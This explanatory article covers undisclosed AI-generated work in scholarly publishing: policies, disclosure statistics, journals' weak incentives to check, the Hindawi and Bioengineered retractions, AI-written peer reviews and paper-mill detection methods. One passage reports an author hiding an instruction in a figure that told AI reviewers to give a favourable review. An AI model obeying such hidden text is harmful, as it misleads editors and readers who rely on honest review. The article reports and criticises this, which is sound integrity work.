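# How undisclosed AI-generated work is caught when gatekeepers do not look for it

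## What counts as undisclosed AI-generated work?

Undisclosed AI-generated work is work whose text, data, images or references an AI system substantially produced, and whose author did not say so even though the rules required it or readers would reasonably expect it. In an early example, the journal *Physica Scripta* published an article on 9 August 2023 about new solutions to a complex mathematical equation. Its third page contained the words "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button, which someone had evidently copied along with the chatbot's output. Reviewers and typesetters missed the phrase, but Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, spotted it and posted it on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on published papers, even anonymously. The authors then confirmed that they had used ChatGPT to help draft the manuscript. The publisher decided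 to retract the paper because they had not declared this, as Gemma Conroy reported in *Nature* in September 2023.

In research publishing, a sleuth is someone like Cabanac who searches published papers for signs of error or fraud, usually as an unpaid volunteer. A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper, which normally stays online but is labelled as retracted. Journals can also take milder steps. A correction fixes a small error that doesn't affect the conclusions, and an expression of concern warns readers while the editors decide what to do.

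Sleuths and publishers learned most of what they know about catching bad papers from dealing with paper mills, businesses that produce low-quality or fabricated papers in bulk and sell them, or places on their author lists. Only some of that experience applies to AI-generated work, because a mill can employ human writers, and a paper that a chatbot drafted may report honest experiments.

A gatekeeper is a person or body whose acceptance gives work its authority, such as a journal, university, court or consulting client. A challenger is anyone who questions the work after or outside the gatekeeper's own check. A challenger has standing, in the broad sense, when someone must consider and answer the challenge. Posting a comment on PubPeer does not by itself give a challenger standing.

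### What the rules allow

In the *Physica Scripta* case, the publisher objected to the lack of disclosure. Whether nondisclosure is the problem depends on what the AI did, and four uses often get confused: polishing sentences the author wrote, writing the prose, supplying the references, and producing the data and images.

Two bodies set the general terms. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations for medical journals, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals and publishers in every field. Large publishers add their own rules. Elsevier updated its *Generative AI policies for journals* in June 2026. Springer Nature sorts uses of AI into green, amber and red in *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) and answers further questions in *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers*.

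| Use | Elsevier | Springer Nature |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Authors may run basic grammar and spelling checks without saying so; they must declare substantive changes to sentence structure or organisation | Authors may polish with AI and should declare AI-assisted copy editing |
| Generated prose | Authors may use AI help if they declare it and edit the result; they may not generate sections to which they contribute nothing intellectually | Authors may have AI draft explanatory summaries if they declare it; they may not present AI-generated conclusions as human |
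| References | AI may suggest sources, but authors must declare this and check them; invented references can lead to rejection | AI may generate references, but authors must make sure they are real; inventing citations is off limits |
| Data and images | AI may draw flow charts and diagrams, with a note in the caption; it may not create or alter microscopy, blots, scans or patient images | Fabricating data is off limits; generative images are generally off limits too, with a few exceptions |

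The rules disagree most about polishing, and they have changed recently. An earlier Springer Nature page, *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, exempted AI copy editing that only improved readability, grammar or formatting. The current guidance reverses that exemption, but Springer Nature's risk framework says only that disclosure "enhances trust and transparency" for green uses. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* has no exemption for polishing and says journals should require authors to disclose whether they used AI-assisted technologies in producing the work. The same light edit can therefore be acceptable without disclosure at one journal and a breach at another. Polished human prose is still human work, though, and failing to declare the polishing is much less serious than failing to declare that a paper was generated.

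The rules on generated prose are more settled. COPE (2023) holds that authors who use AI in writing must state which tool they used and how, and that they are responsible for every word. The consequences of not disclosing are less clear. COPE's 2025 retraction guidelines, as described in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, list "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence (AI)" among the forms of misrepresentation that justify retraction, alongside fraud and identity theft. Read literally, that would include undeclared use of AI to polish prose. ICMJE is more guarded, stating that nondisclosure "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances". Advice from a COPE forum, summarised in The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025), is milder still. Editors should get authors to correct the disclosure statement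 and avoid rejecting a manuscript on suspicion of undeclared AI alone, though they may reject it if the authors cannot settle the concern.

Disclosing AI use does not excuse invented references or data. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* covers data fabrication and falsification, which includes deceptive manipulation of images. The publisher John Benjamins's *AI Policy*, last updated on 26 November 2026, says that faking results, data or images is unethical whatever the author declares. ICMJE's list is explicitly open-ended but does not mention fabricated references. This omission matters because a chatbot can invent a plausible citation without the author intending to deceive, so editors have to judge case by case whether the author was fraudulent or careless. Synthetic data can be legitimate when it is part of the research design and the methods section describes it.

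The rules are still changing. ICMJE (2026) added its separate section on AI only in January. *Global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research* describes a common format that STM, the trade association of scholarly publishers, is developing with COPE and others. Since October 2026, JMIR, a publisher of digital-health journals, has asked every author a dedicated question about AI and published the answer.

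### How much AI text journals publish, and how little authors declare

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, tested whether such rules change what authors do. They studied 5,114 journals from the top quartile of the Journal Citation Reports and the 5.2 million papers these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a policy on AI use. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI use, and two allowed it without disclosure. The other 1,529 journals had no policy. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

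To measure AI use, He and Bu counted adjectives in the abstracts. Chatbots and human authors favour different ones, so a pool of abstracts from both should show a blend of two frequency patterns:

observed pattern = (1 − α) × human pattern + α × AI pattern

He and Bu estimated the AI share of the pool as the value of α that made the observed adjectives most probable. Two other word-counting methods gave nearly the same curve (correlations of 0.94 and 0.98). The commercial detector ZeroGPT, which they ran on 30 abstracts a month, matched it less closely (0.66).

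The AI share rose steeply from 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and it rose at the same rate in journals with and without an AI policy. The growth was fastest in the physical sciences, in mostly open-access journals and among authors from non-English-speaking countries. This is weaker evidence that the policies failed than the paper's title suggests. Nearly all the policies permit AI writing if the author declares it, so there was little reason to expect them to reduce it. He and Bu also did not know when each journal adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to have had an effect.

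Of the 75,172 papers from 2023 onwards whose full text He and Bu could obtain, 76, or about one in a thousand, disclosed the use of AI for writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. In that quarter, the estimated AI share was roughly 17%, about forty times the disclosure rate.

He and Bu describe this as forty papers with signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. Nobody identified those forty papers, because the method estimates a proportion for a whole body of text and cannot show that any single paper contains AI prose. It also cannot distinguish text that AI polished from text that AI generated. Some of the forty probably had nothing to declare under their journal's rules, so the ratio is not a measure of violations.

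Other estimates are similar. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, searched the full text of journal articles for words that large language models overuse, such as "pivotal" and "additionally". Gray projected the fastest yearly growth before ChatGPT forward to 2024 and found that about 730,000 more articles than expected contained at least two of eight marker words, or 12% of the year's output. The control words "red", "blue" and "yellow" showed no such jump. Other researchers' figures for 2024 that Gray lists range from 7% in the Nature group of journals to around 16% in one full-text study. These are all estimates for pools of papers too, and Gray notes that people sometimes use these words themselves.

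In the Web of Science database, Gray found a visible disclosure of AI use in 1,551 of about 2.6 million articles from 2024, or 0.06%. He and Bu reached a similar figure by a different method. Journals that look at submissions find higher rates. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a summary of two research letters, gives 3.3% for the JAMA Network's journals and 5.7% for the BMJ's, and says both are probably undercounts.

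Disclosure appears to be much more common at computer science conferences than in journals. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) used a language model to extract disclosure statements from 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on language processing. They found statements in 64% of the ICLR submissions and 40% of the EMNLP papers. The comparison with journals is loose because researchers in these fields know the tools unusually well and the conferences gave them an obvious place to disclose. ICLR encouraged a separate section, and EMNLP offered a checklist. Still, the results suggest that many authors will declare AI use when the venue makes it routine.

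Mohapatra and Pruthi found one disclosure statement, word for word, in 95 different ICLR submissions. Overlapping authorship did not explain the repetition, and the AI-text detector Pangram flagged the statement itself as AI-generated. According to the statement, the model had only improved the language and had played no part in the ideas, methods or experiments. A text that fits 95 unrelated papers tells readers very little about any of them, and Mohapatra and Pruthi worry that such disclosures are "performative", written to comply with the policy rather than to inform anyone.

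The ICLR statements as a whole give some support to the worry, since 96.5% mentioned editing the text and 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. When Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists which uses most need disclosing, synthetic data came top and editing for readability came near the bottom. Part of the gap in the statements must reflect how common editing is. Nobody checked the statements against what the authors had done, so they cannot show how much generation went unmentioned. Even an accurate statement has limits. Mirończuk (2026) argues in *When disclosure rules are not enough* that naming a tool and a task documents the use of a model but does not show that the author understands the resulting claims and could defend them.

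### Why authors keep quiet

Some authors leave AI use undisclosed without intending to deceive. He and Bu suggest that many do not know the new rules well or cannot tell how much use calls for a declaration, which is plausible given the disagreement over polishing. A survey of 777 researchers cited by Mohapatra and Pruthi found that people also fail to disclose because they judge their use appropriate or consider AI help too normal to need mentioning.

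Other authors avoid disclosure because they fear biased editorial reviews, according to RheumNow, a rheumatology news site reporting on JAMA's updated guidance. Disclosure has another drawback, mainly for people writing in a second language. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that declaring a translation tool can reveal to reviewers that the author is not a native English speaker.

The fear has some experimental support. Mirończuk describes a 2023 study in which Niszczota and Conway asked 402 Americans to judge a researcher who had delegated part of a project either to a language model or to a PhD student. Participants found delegation to the model less morally acceptable, trusted the researcher less to oversee future projects, and expected less accurate work. They were not told whether the researcher had checked the output. They were also lay people, and editors might react differently.

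A newer experiment points partly the other way. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi, Akpinar and colleagues (2026) showed readers research abstracts with different levels of declared AI involvement. When nothing was disclosed, readers speculated about who had written the text. Disclosure ended the suspicion and raised trust. But abstracts written entirely by a model scored lowest on both quality and trust, while human abstracts with AI editing scored highest on clarity.

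Taken together, the two experiments suggest that authors risk little by declaring AI editing but much more by declaring AI-generated prose. Their disclosures roughly fit this pattern. Gray cites a study in which about 80% of explicit disclosures were for proofreading and editing and about 3.5% were for generating text. In surveys, using AI to generate text is a good deal more common than that. In a 2025 Springer Nature survey, which Gray also cites, researchers said that about half of their AI use went undisclosed, and more than three quarters among PhD students and early-career researchers.

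Some of this appears to be deliberate. In spring 2024, when several studies publicised words such as "delve" as marks of chatbot prose, those words abruptly stopped spreading or declined in new papers, while less famous marker words kept rising. Gray suggests that authors may have learned that the words were bad style, or may have been hiding their use of a chatbot. Gray cannot say which applies to whom, but observes that an author who only wanted better prose, and was comfortable about using the tool, would have acknowledged it in the paper, and few did.

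## Why do journals and other gatekeepers seldom look for it?

Few authors declare that they used AI, so editors who want to know have to check for themselves. They have several reasons not to, most of which would apply even to editors who care a lot about accuracy.

### What checking costs a journal

Many open-access journals, which are free to read, charge authors a fee for each paper they publish and earn nothing from papers they reject. An editor who rejects a paper on suspicion costs the publisher money. According to an Undark article republished by Social Science Space, much of this income comes from special issues, which are collections of papers on one theme, often put together by guest editors. When the open-access publisher Hindawi stopped publishing special issues for three months, its owner, Wiley, lost $9 million in revenue in one quarter, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley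 to stop using Hindawi name amid $18 million revenue decline* (2023). Journals funded by subscriptions lose no fee when they reject a paper, so this pressure is weaker there.

Checking also takes time that editors and reviewers lack. Reviewers are mostly unpaid academics, and their workload is growing. Annual output of research papers worldwide rose from 3.9 million in 2019 to 5.7 million in 2024, according to *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a report on publishers' integrity work commissioned by the trade association STM. One journal covering AI received 10,000 submissions in 2023. Its editor, Reza Langari, said that prescreening removed more than 80% of them, including some that clearly came from paper mills or AI tools. But reviewers often failed to respond, and decisions sometimes passed to associate editors. Sage, which had recently acquired the journal, later retracted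 more than 450 of its papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts more than 450 papers from journal it acquired last year* (2024).

Investigating a paper after publication costs even more. Integrity teams are small and new, and searching published articles is very slow, according to UKSG's *Correcting the record*, whose author works for a company that sells tools for such searches. A researcher whose paper is under suspicion may also sue. One such suit failed, as Retraction Watch reported in *Lawsuit fails to block retraction of paper*, but a publisher has to pay for its defence even when it wins. Legal pressure can also work without a trial. Retraction Watch reported in August 2026 that a news outlet had dropped a story about plagiarism allegations after a Cambridge professor hired a law firm. Neither dispute was about AI authorship.

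Finally, journals have an incentive not to look, because a retraction is a public admission that their own review failed. In *BERA's delusional, self-serving retraction statement*, Vainker, a critic of the British Educational Research Association, complains that it took nine months to retract a paper with 21 fake references. Vainker says that when the association eventually retracted 19 articles from its flagship journal, it presented itself as the hero of the story. Vainker is hostile to the association and involved in the dispute, but the account is consistent with that incentive.

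Jonas Oppenlaender, a researcher at the University of Oulu, compared ten publishers using retraction records from 1997 to early 2026 and found that their retraction rates also varied by two orders of magnitude. Elsevier had the lowest rate of the nine largest, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most, new analysis finds*. Oppenlaender attributes the spread partly to editorial cultures and detection strategies. If he is right, a low retraction rate may as easily mean that a publisher seldom looks for problems as that it has few to find.

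### A worked example

These costs fit into a simple inequality. A journal has a financial reason to look only if

p × L > C + F + G

Here p is the probability that an outsider exposes the problem, and L is the journal's loss if that happens. C is the cost of checking, F is the fee income the journal loses by rejecting what the check finds, and G is the goodwill it loses among authors, including honest ones whom the check wrongly accuses.

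The numbers in this example are invented. A journal publishes 1,000 papers a year for a fee of $2,000 each, and 50 of them contain undisclosed AI-generated work that a check would catch. Checking every paper at $100 apiece costs $100,000, rejecting the 50 loses another $100,000 in fees, and the lost goodwill is worth $20,000. Checking therefore costs the journal $220,000 a year. If it doesn't check, outsiders expose one of the 50 papers each year, and the journal spends $10,000 dealing with it. The journal is $210,000 a year better off if it never checks.

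Outsiders would have to expose 22 of the 50 papers every year for checking to break even. A rarer but larger loss could more easily make checking worthwhile. Suppose a major database dropped the journal and authors then stayed away for two years, costing it $4 million in fees. A 1% chance of this each year would raise the expected annual loss only to $50,000, but if the chance were above about 5%, checking would save money.

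The inequality leaves out the harm to readers who rely on a bad paper, because the journal does not bear it. It also leaves out professional pride, which leads some editors to check even when the journal would lose by it. Journals have less reason to look for undisclosed AI prose in an otherwise honest paper than for fraud. If someone exposes the paper, the editor may only have to ask for a corrected disclosure statement, so L is small. An editor who suspects AI prose is also more likely to accuse an innocent author than one who has found a duplicated image, so G is larger.

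### Universities and the assumption of good faith

Universities face a similar calculation when someone accuses a member of their staff. The university pays for the inquiry, and if it upholds the complaint, it may lose a colleague, grants and some of its reputation. Universities do sometimes act anyway. After the University of Sydney investigated a former research fellow, a journal retracted two papers in which several figures were "likely fabricated", according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads*. By then the researcher had left, so the university had less to lose. Outside pressure can also prompt an investigation. Retraction Watch says a journal and a university opened investigations into a death linked to gene editing after it and *Science* published their reporting.

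In a similar case, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-generated messages on a Reddit forum, without telling the participants, to test whether a model could change people's minds. The forum's moderators made the experiment public. Retraction Watch reported that the university stood by its approval of the project but gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter ethics reviews. The researchers had not followed recommendations that the university's ethics committee made beforehand.

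Peer review was also designed for honest authors. Reviewers usually assess whether the methods suit the question and whether the conclusions follow from the reported results, on the assumption that somebody did the work. In Taylor & Francis' *Dealing with the perils of "paper mills"*, Todd Hummel, a publishing director there, said that editors at the journal *Bioengineered* had treated submissions "in good faith" and had not presumed that any were fabricated. He said the journal began asking authors for raw data only after a paper mill had targeted it. In slides from a talk, Flintoft (2024), of Wiley, described the older approach as publishing "based on trust and tradition", with minimal identity checks on authors, reviewers and editors.

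Relying on good faith is riskier now that AI can write fluently, because clumsy writing used to be one of the few signs of fabrication that a reviewer could see without the data. Adam Day, who runs the publishing analytics company Clear Skies, told Chemistry World that about one in 50 papers has patterns suggesting a paper mill, and blamed the failure of peer review. His company sells the analysis behind such figures, which are estimates of suspected fraud, not of AI authorship.

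### When the incentive reverses

Hindawi's collapse shows how large L can become when exposure affects a whole publisher. The documented problems were mainly paper mills and manipulated peer review, with little AI authorship. Wiley bought Hindawi in January 2021 for about $300 million. Paper mills were getting papers into special issues, where guest editors had a lot of influence. Retraction Watch found that one professor became a guest editor at two journals by posing as a former student and writing from the student's email account.

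Outsiders had given plenty of warning. Undark's *In a Tipster's Note, a View of Science Publishing's Achilles Heel* (2023) reports that in April 2022 a tipster wrote to some 40 journal editors, including some at Wiley, alleging that a group was running a paid publishing scam through special issues. James Heathers, a critic of publishers who blogs as jamesclaims, reports in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2* that PubPeer already held more than 2,000 comments on Hindawi papers before August 2022, when, he says, Wiley's staff noticed the problem. Hindawi and Wiley had both stated that they did not monitor PubPeer and investigated its comments only if someone raised them directly. Heathers sees this as a colossal failure of governance. The inequality also predicts it, since the publisher lost nothing by ignoring a comment.

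In September 2022 Hindawi announced 511 retractions, and in October it suspended special issues. In March 2023 Clarivate, which runs Web of Science, removed 19 Hindawi journals from the database. This is called deindexing, or delisting, and makes a journal far less attractive to authors. Hindawi retracted over 8,000 articles in 2023, more than Retraction Watch had ever recorded in a year from all publishers combined.

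Wiley's chief executive at the time, Brian Napack, told investors that the disruption had taken $30 million off expected revenue growth in the fiscal year that ended in April 2023 (*Q4 2023 John Wiley & Sons Inc. Earnings Call*, 2023). Wiley expected to lose another $35–40 million in revenue the following year. Together, the two losses come to roughly $65–70 million, more than a fifth of the purchase price, although lost revenue is not the same as lost profit. Wiley retired the Hindawi name and closed four heavily compromised journals. In May 2024, having retracted more than 11,300 papers over two years, it announced that it would close 19 more journals (UKSG, 2024). A spokesperson attributed those closures to other factors, such as low submission rates.

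It is unclear how much of the loss came from deindexing. Liz Ferguson, a senior vice president at Wiley, attributed an $18 million shortfall in one quarter to the pause in publishing, fewer submissions to the delisted journals, and the company's own decisions about its portfolio. The clean-up began six months before Clarivate delisted the journals, so the delisting cannot have started it, although it gave Wiley a strong reason to continue.

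Clarivate's part is easier to trace at *Bioengineered*. Staff at the journal's publisher, Taylor & Francis, became suspicious in 2021, when submissions jumped and several authors asked to change the author lists of their papers. The publisher tightened its checks, and in 2023 Hummel said that the historical problems were under control. Clarivate nevertheless put the journal on hold in 2024. A hold usually lasts about six weeks, but Clarivate can extend it to give a publisher time to investigate, and it gave *Bioengineered* a year. In March 2025 a group led by René Aquarius, a neurosurgery researcher at Radboud University, posted an analysis of some 900 of the journal's articles. A quarter of them showed signs of duplicated or manipulated images, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine.

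Clarivate delisted *Bioengineered* the next month. Taylor & Francis had retracted 86 of the journal's papers since January 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *Web of Science delists bioengineering journal in wake of paper mill cleanup* (2025). In July 2025 the publisher suspended new submissions and put "under investigation" notices on more than 1,000 articles. It retracted 119 more papers in October 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026).

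Taylor & Francis retracted more papers in one month than it had in the three years before the delisting. Some of these retractions must have come from earlier work, since investigations are slow. But the publisher's incentives had also changed. With submissions suspended, the journal had no new fees to lose, and its best hope of returning to the database was to finish the clean-up. The journal must wait up to two years to reapply, but Clarivate says it may shorten the wait for publishers who investigate problems themselves and correct the record promptly.

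The threat of delisting is a weaker incentive, though, when a publisher cannot tell whether a clean-up will save its journal. Aquarius, whose own analysis had found the backlog, thought it "strange" that Clarivate had dropped a journal after giving it a year to act against the paper mill, and asked what the publisher had missed. Clarivate would not say which of its 24 quality criteria the journal had failed.

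Clarivate delisted Elsevier's journal *Science of the Total Environment* in November 2025. Elsevier has retracted 165 of the journal's papers in 2026, mostly for suspicious authorship changes or editors' conflicts of interest, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026). At another of its journals, the *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules*, Elsevier says it became aware of possible manipulation in some special issues in 2025 and then widened its search. It has retracted 120 papers there since June 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues*. All these retractions concern manipulation or misconduct by people, and undisclosed AI use alone has not yet led to retractions on a comparable scale.

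### Gatekeepers who use AI themselves

Some peer reviewers now use a chatbot to do part of their work. *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025) reports that Graham Neubig, an AI researcher, received reviews of his work for ICLR 2026 that were wordy and full of bullet points and that asked for unusual statistical analyses. He suspected that an AI had written them and offered a reward on X to anyone who could scan all the conference's submissions and reviews. The detection company Pangram replied the next day. It screened 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews, classified 15,899 of the reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half of the reviews.

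Pangram sells detection software, and nobody knows how many reviews are really AI-generated. As a check, the company ran its classifier on reviews from ICLR 2022, written before ChatGPT existed. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's method with its own on reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's method classified 24% of the reviews as AI-generated, 32% as AI-refined and 44% as human, while the paper's own method classified 5%, 61% and 34%, respectively. Both methods classified more than half of the reviews as AI-generated or AI-refined, and they differ mainly in how many they classified as fully AI-generated.

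A reviewer who has not read a paper closely is unlikely to notice that its author did not write it. AI reviews also resemble one another more than human reviews do, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), so a second or third may add little to the first. Some authors seem to count on AI reviewers. In a paper published in a biomechanics journal, the sleuth Nick Brown found a hidden instruction to give the paper a good review. It was in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The publisher retracted the paper, Retraction Watch reported.

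AI reviewing can be useful when the organisers are open about it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in which a model produced reviews in less than a day. It reports that participants in an optional survey, which drew 5,834 responses, preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, although the model misread some equations and tables. ICLR's organisers objected more to carelessness than to AI itself. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, they held reviewers responsible for what they submitted and warned that false claims or invented references could lead to the rejection of the reviewers' own papers.

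In May 2026 the two editors and the deputy editor of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom. At least nine of its 31 references pointed to articles that did not exist or gave the wrong journal or authors. Two scholars told Retraction Watch that they had not written the papers the editorial attributed to them (*Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*). Taylor & Francis retracted the editorial on 12 November 2026 because the editors' answers had not resolved its concerns, Retraction Watch reported. Fabricated references often come from chatbots, but nobody has publicly established that the editors used one.

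The Polish journal *Biology of Sport* is correcting papers by its own editor-in-chief that cite nonexistent works. He denies using AI. The journal acted after an inquiry from Retraction Watch, which reported the case in *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*. In this case, the person who would normally check an author's references was the author.

### What publishers say in reply

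Publishers argue that the view that editors do not look is out of date. STM's report, based on interviews with 18 experts at 13 organisations, describes integrity teams that began with two or three people and now exceed 100 at some large publishers. One publisher said that a new tool had screened more than two million submissions in eight or nine months. Some publishers now monitor PubPeer, and one said that it treats even anonymous comments as allegations worth investigating. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research integrity director, told Times Higher Education that the publisher's integrity team has tripled to 55 people.

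Publishers also share screening tools through the STM Integrity Hub. More than 35 of them use it to check about 125,000 papers a month, and it flags roughly 1,000 as suspect, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026). Sharing lowers the cost of checking, especially for small publishers that could not build such tools alone. However, the Hub mainly targets paper mills, and its members are a small fraction of the world's thousands of publishers. It also flags less than 1% of the papers it screens, while Day estimates that 2% of papers look like paper-mill products. This gap hints that some get through, but the two figures may cover different kinds of paper.

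Publishers also argue that they owe authors due process. Screening software flags honest papers too, so a person has to judge each case. The publisher must then gather evidence, hear from the authors and often wait for their university, while legal and privacy rules limit what it can disclose. A clear case of plagiarism may take weeks, and a disputed one may take years. STM adds that public accusations can harm authors whom an investigation later clears. This is a good reason to be careful once a complaint has arrived, but it explains less about why thousands of public comments did not prompt Hindawi to open an investigation.

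## How were paper mills detected?

Paper mills were exposed by people who compared papers with one another. An editor judges one manuscript at a time, and a competent fake can look normal on its own. But mills save money by reusing text, images and templates, and by returning to journals that have accepted their work, so anyone who recognises one mill's paper can search for others with the same features. Nearly all the evidence for these methods concerns fraud, and much of it predates ChatGPT. That evidence does not show whether the methods still work when an AI generates new text and images for every paper.

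### Tortured phrases

In 2021 Guillaume Cabanac, who later spotted the "Regenerate response" paper, and two colleagues noticed that some computer science articles used bizarre substitutes for standard terms. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) lists "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", "haze figuring" for "cloud computing" and "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise". Such phrases typically come from paraphrasing software, which plagiarists use to swap words for synonyms so that a plagiarism checker won't match the passage to the original. The software doesn't treat "breast cancer" as a fixed term and turns it into "bosom peril", an example from Cabanac's *Problematic Paper Screener* (2025).

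In May 2021 the three searched Dimensions, a large database of research papers, for 30 of these phrases. Elsevier's *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matches. Its median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in the volumes from 2018 to 2020 to 25 days in those from early 2021. The three also found 111 overlapping groups of ten or more papers whose submission, revision and acceptance dates matched to within a day. They had no proof of what had happened and asked others to investigate.

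Cabanac then built the Problematic Paper Screener, a public website that automates the search. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov describe its two steps in *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (2022). Software queries Dimensions for known phrases, and people then read the papers, which is slower, and confirm or reject the suspicion. In 2022 the site listed 2,088 suspect papers. Users had classified 744 as problematic and had yet to assess the rest.

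By May 2025 the list of phrases had grown from 276 to more than 7,000. That January, Cabanac counted nearly 19,000 papers with at least five of them. The threshold matters because some phrases also have innocent uses. According to the Problematic Paper Screener's *'Tortured Phrases' Detector* page, the site shows a paper only if it contains five phrases or one unmistakable one, such as "sign to clamor". Only 3% of the papers with at least one match meet that standard.

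The software still makes mistakes. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues compared the site with a new program that searches the text of articles directly. Of the 200 results they analysed, 100 were phrases that both programs had correctly found. Another 48 were false alarms, which they traced to the database's indexing and the site's queries. The new program had missed the other 52, partly because it skipped figures, tables and reference lists.

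Publishers' integrity managers had already asked Cabanac and Labbé to train staff after an earlier study of theirs, according to *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022). The Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and IEEE among the publishers that use the tool. The STM Integrity Hub has used it since at least April 2023. Cabanac says the screener has been instrumental in more than 1,000 retractions.

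### Duplicated images

In 2018 Jana Christopher, an image analyst at the publisher FEBS Press, described sets of submitted manuscripts with suspicious western blots, which are images that show proteins as dark bands. Blots from supposedly unrelated experiments had identical backgrounds and very similar bands, as if someone had pasted bands from a common stock onto the same empty background. The manuscripts had no obvious authors or institutions in common. As Cardenuto, Moreira and Rocha explain in *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* (2024), people who reuse images dishonestly usually belong to the same laboratory, so shared images in apparently unconnected manuscripts pointed to an outside supplier.

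Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who searches papers for image problems, and other investigators followed up Christopher's warning. By March 2021 they had listed more than 1,300 suspected paper-mill articles, of which journals had retracted 370. Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, had examined 20,621 papers and found inappropriate duplications in 782 of them (3.8%). That study looked for repeated images within each paper, which may reveal an honest mix-up or one author's fraud. Finding a mill requires comparing images across papers, which nobody can do from memory for thousands of articles.

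Cardenuto and colleagues wrote a program that extracts the figures from a collection of papers, cuts them into panels, and turns each panel into a numerical description that changes little if someone resizes, crops or mirrors the image. Panels with similar descriptions are candidate matches, and the program links the papers that share them. In a test with 121 suspected paper-mill articles among 4,869 papers, it linked articles that had reused one another's figures. Cardenuto and colleagues stress that it finds shared content and can't establish intent. According to the editorial *Serving the scientific community*, the FEBS Press journal *FEBS Open Bio* had originally missed several paper-mill articles but retracted them after new software found duplications between papers.

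### Wrong genes and wrong instruments

Some fakes describe experiments that could not have worked. Cancer researchers often use a short strand of DNA or RNA to detect a gene or switch it off, and they publish the strand's sequence so that others can repeat the work. If the sequence matches a different gene, or no gene, the reported result makes no sense. Cyril Labbé, a co-author of the tortured-phrases study, and Australian researchers helped develop a detector for such errors that is now part of the screener. According to CNRS Le Journal (2022), the magazine of France's national research agency, the detector flagged more than 700 cancer papers from 2014 to 2018, which other articles had already cited more than 20,000 times.

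An honest scientist can also mistype a sequence or copy a wrong one, so one such error proves little. The screener also has a detector for problematic cell lines, and a group that included Reese Richardson and Luís Amaral of Northwestern University developed a way to find papers that misidentify the microscopes they used. These checks compare a paper with known facts, so unlike the search for duplicated images, they can expose a paper that shares nothing with any other.

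### Editors, authors and dates

A mill also has to get its papers accepted, and some evidence of how that happens is public. PLOS ONE, a large open-access journal, names the editor who handled each paper. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, used these names to look for editors with suspicious records. The journal had published 276,956 articles since 2006 and retracted 702. For each of its 18,329 editors, they calculated how many retracted papers to expect by chance, given the years in which the editor had accepted papers, and flagged editors who had significantly more.

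As an invented example, suppose an editor accepted 200 papers in a year when one paper in 400 was later retracted. The editor's expected number of retractions would be 0.5. One retraction would mean little, but eight would be very unlikely to happen by chance. With thousands of editors to test, some would look suspicious by accident, so Richardson and colleagues set the threshold to keep false alarms to about 5% of the editors flagged.

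The test flagged 22 editors for retractions and 33 for papers that had drawn comments on PubPeer, with some overlap. Adding editors whose own submissions went unusually often to flagged colleagues brought the group to 45. These 45 were 0.25% of PLOS ONE's editors and had handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30.2% of those it retracted. By these figures, the journal had retracted roughly one in 17 of the papers they accepted, compared with about one in 560 of those accepted by other editors. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted. Editors in one close group, active from 2020 to 2023 and spread over four countries, sent most of their submissions to one another. The journal has retracted more than half of the papers this group accepted, with nearly identical notices.

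The 30.2% is less striking than it looks because the test selected many of these editors for having accepted retracted papers. PLOS may also have discovered the close group itself and reviewed its papers together, which would explain the similar notices and raise the group's share of retractions. The exchange of submissions is better evidence of collusion, though a few repeated pairings are expected because authors can recommend an editor. Quick acceptance was a weaker clue here than at *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. It flagged 88 editors but only seven authors who seemed to seek them out, and PLOS ONE had at first encouraged its editors to be fast.

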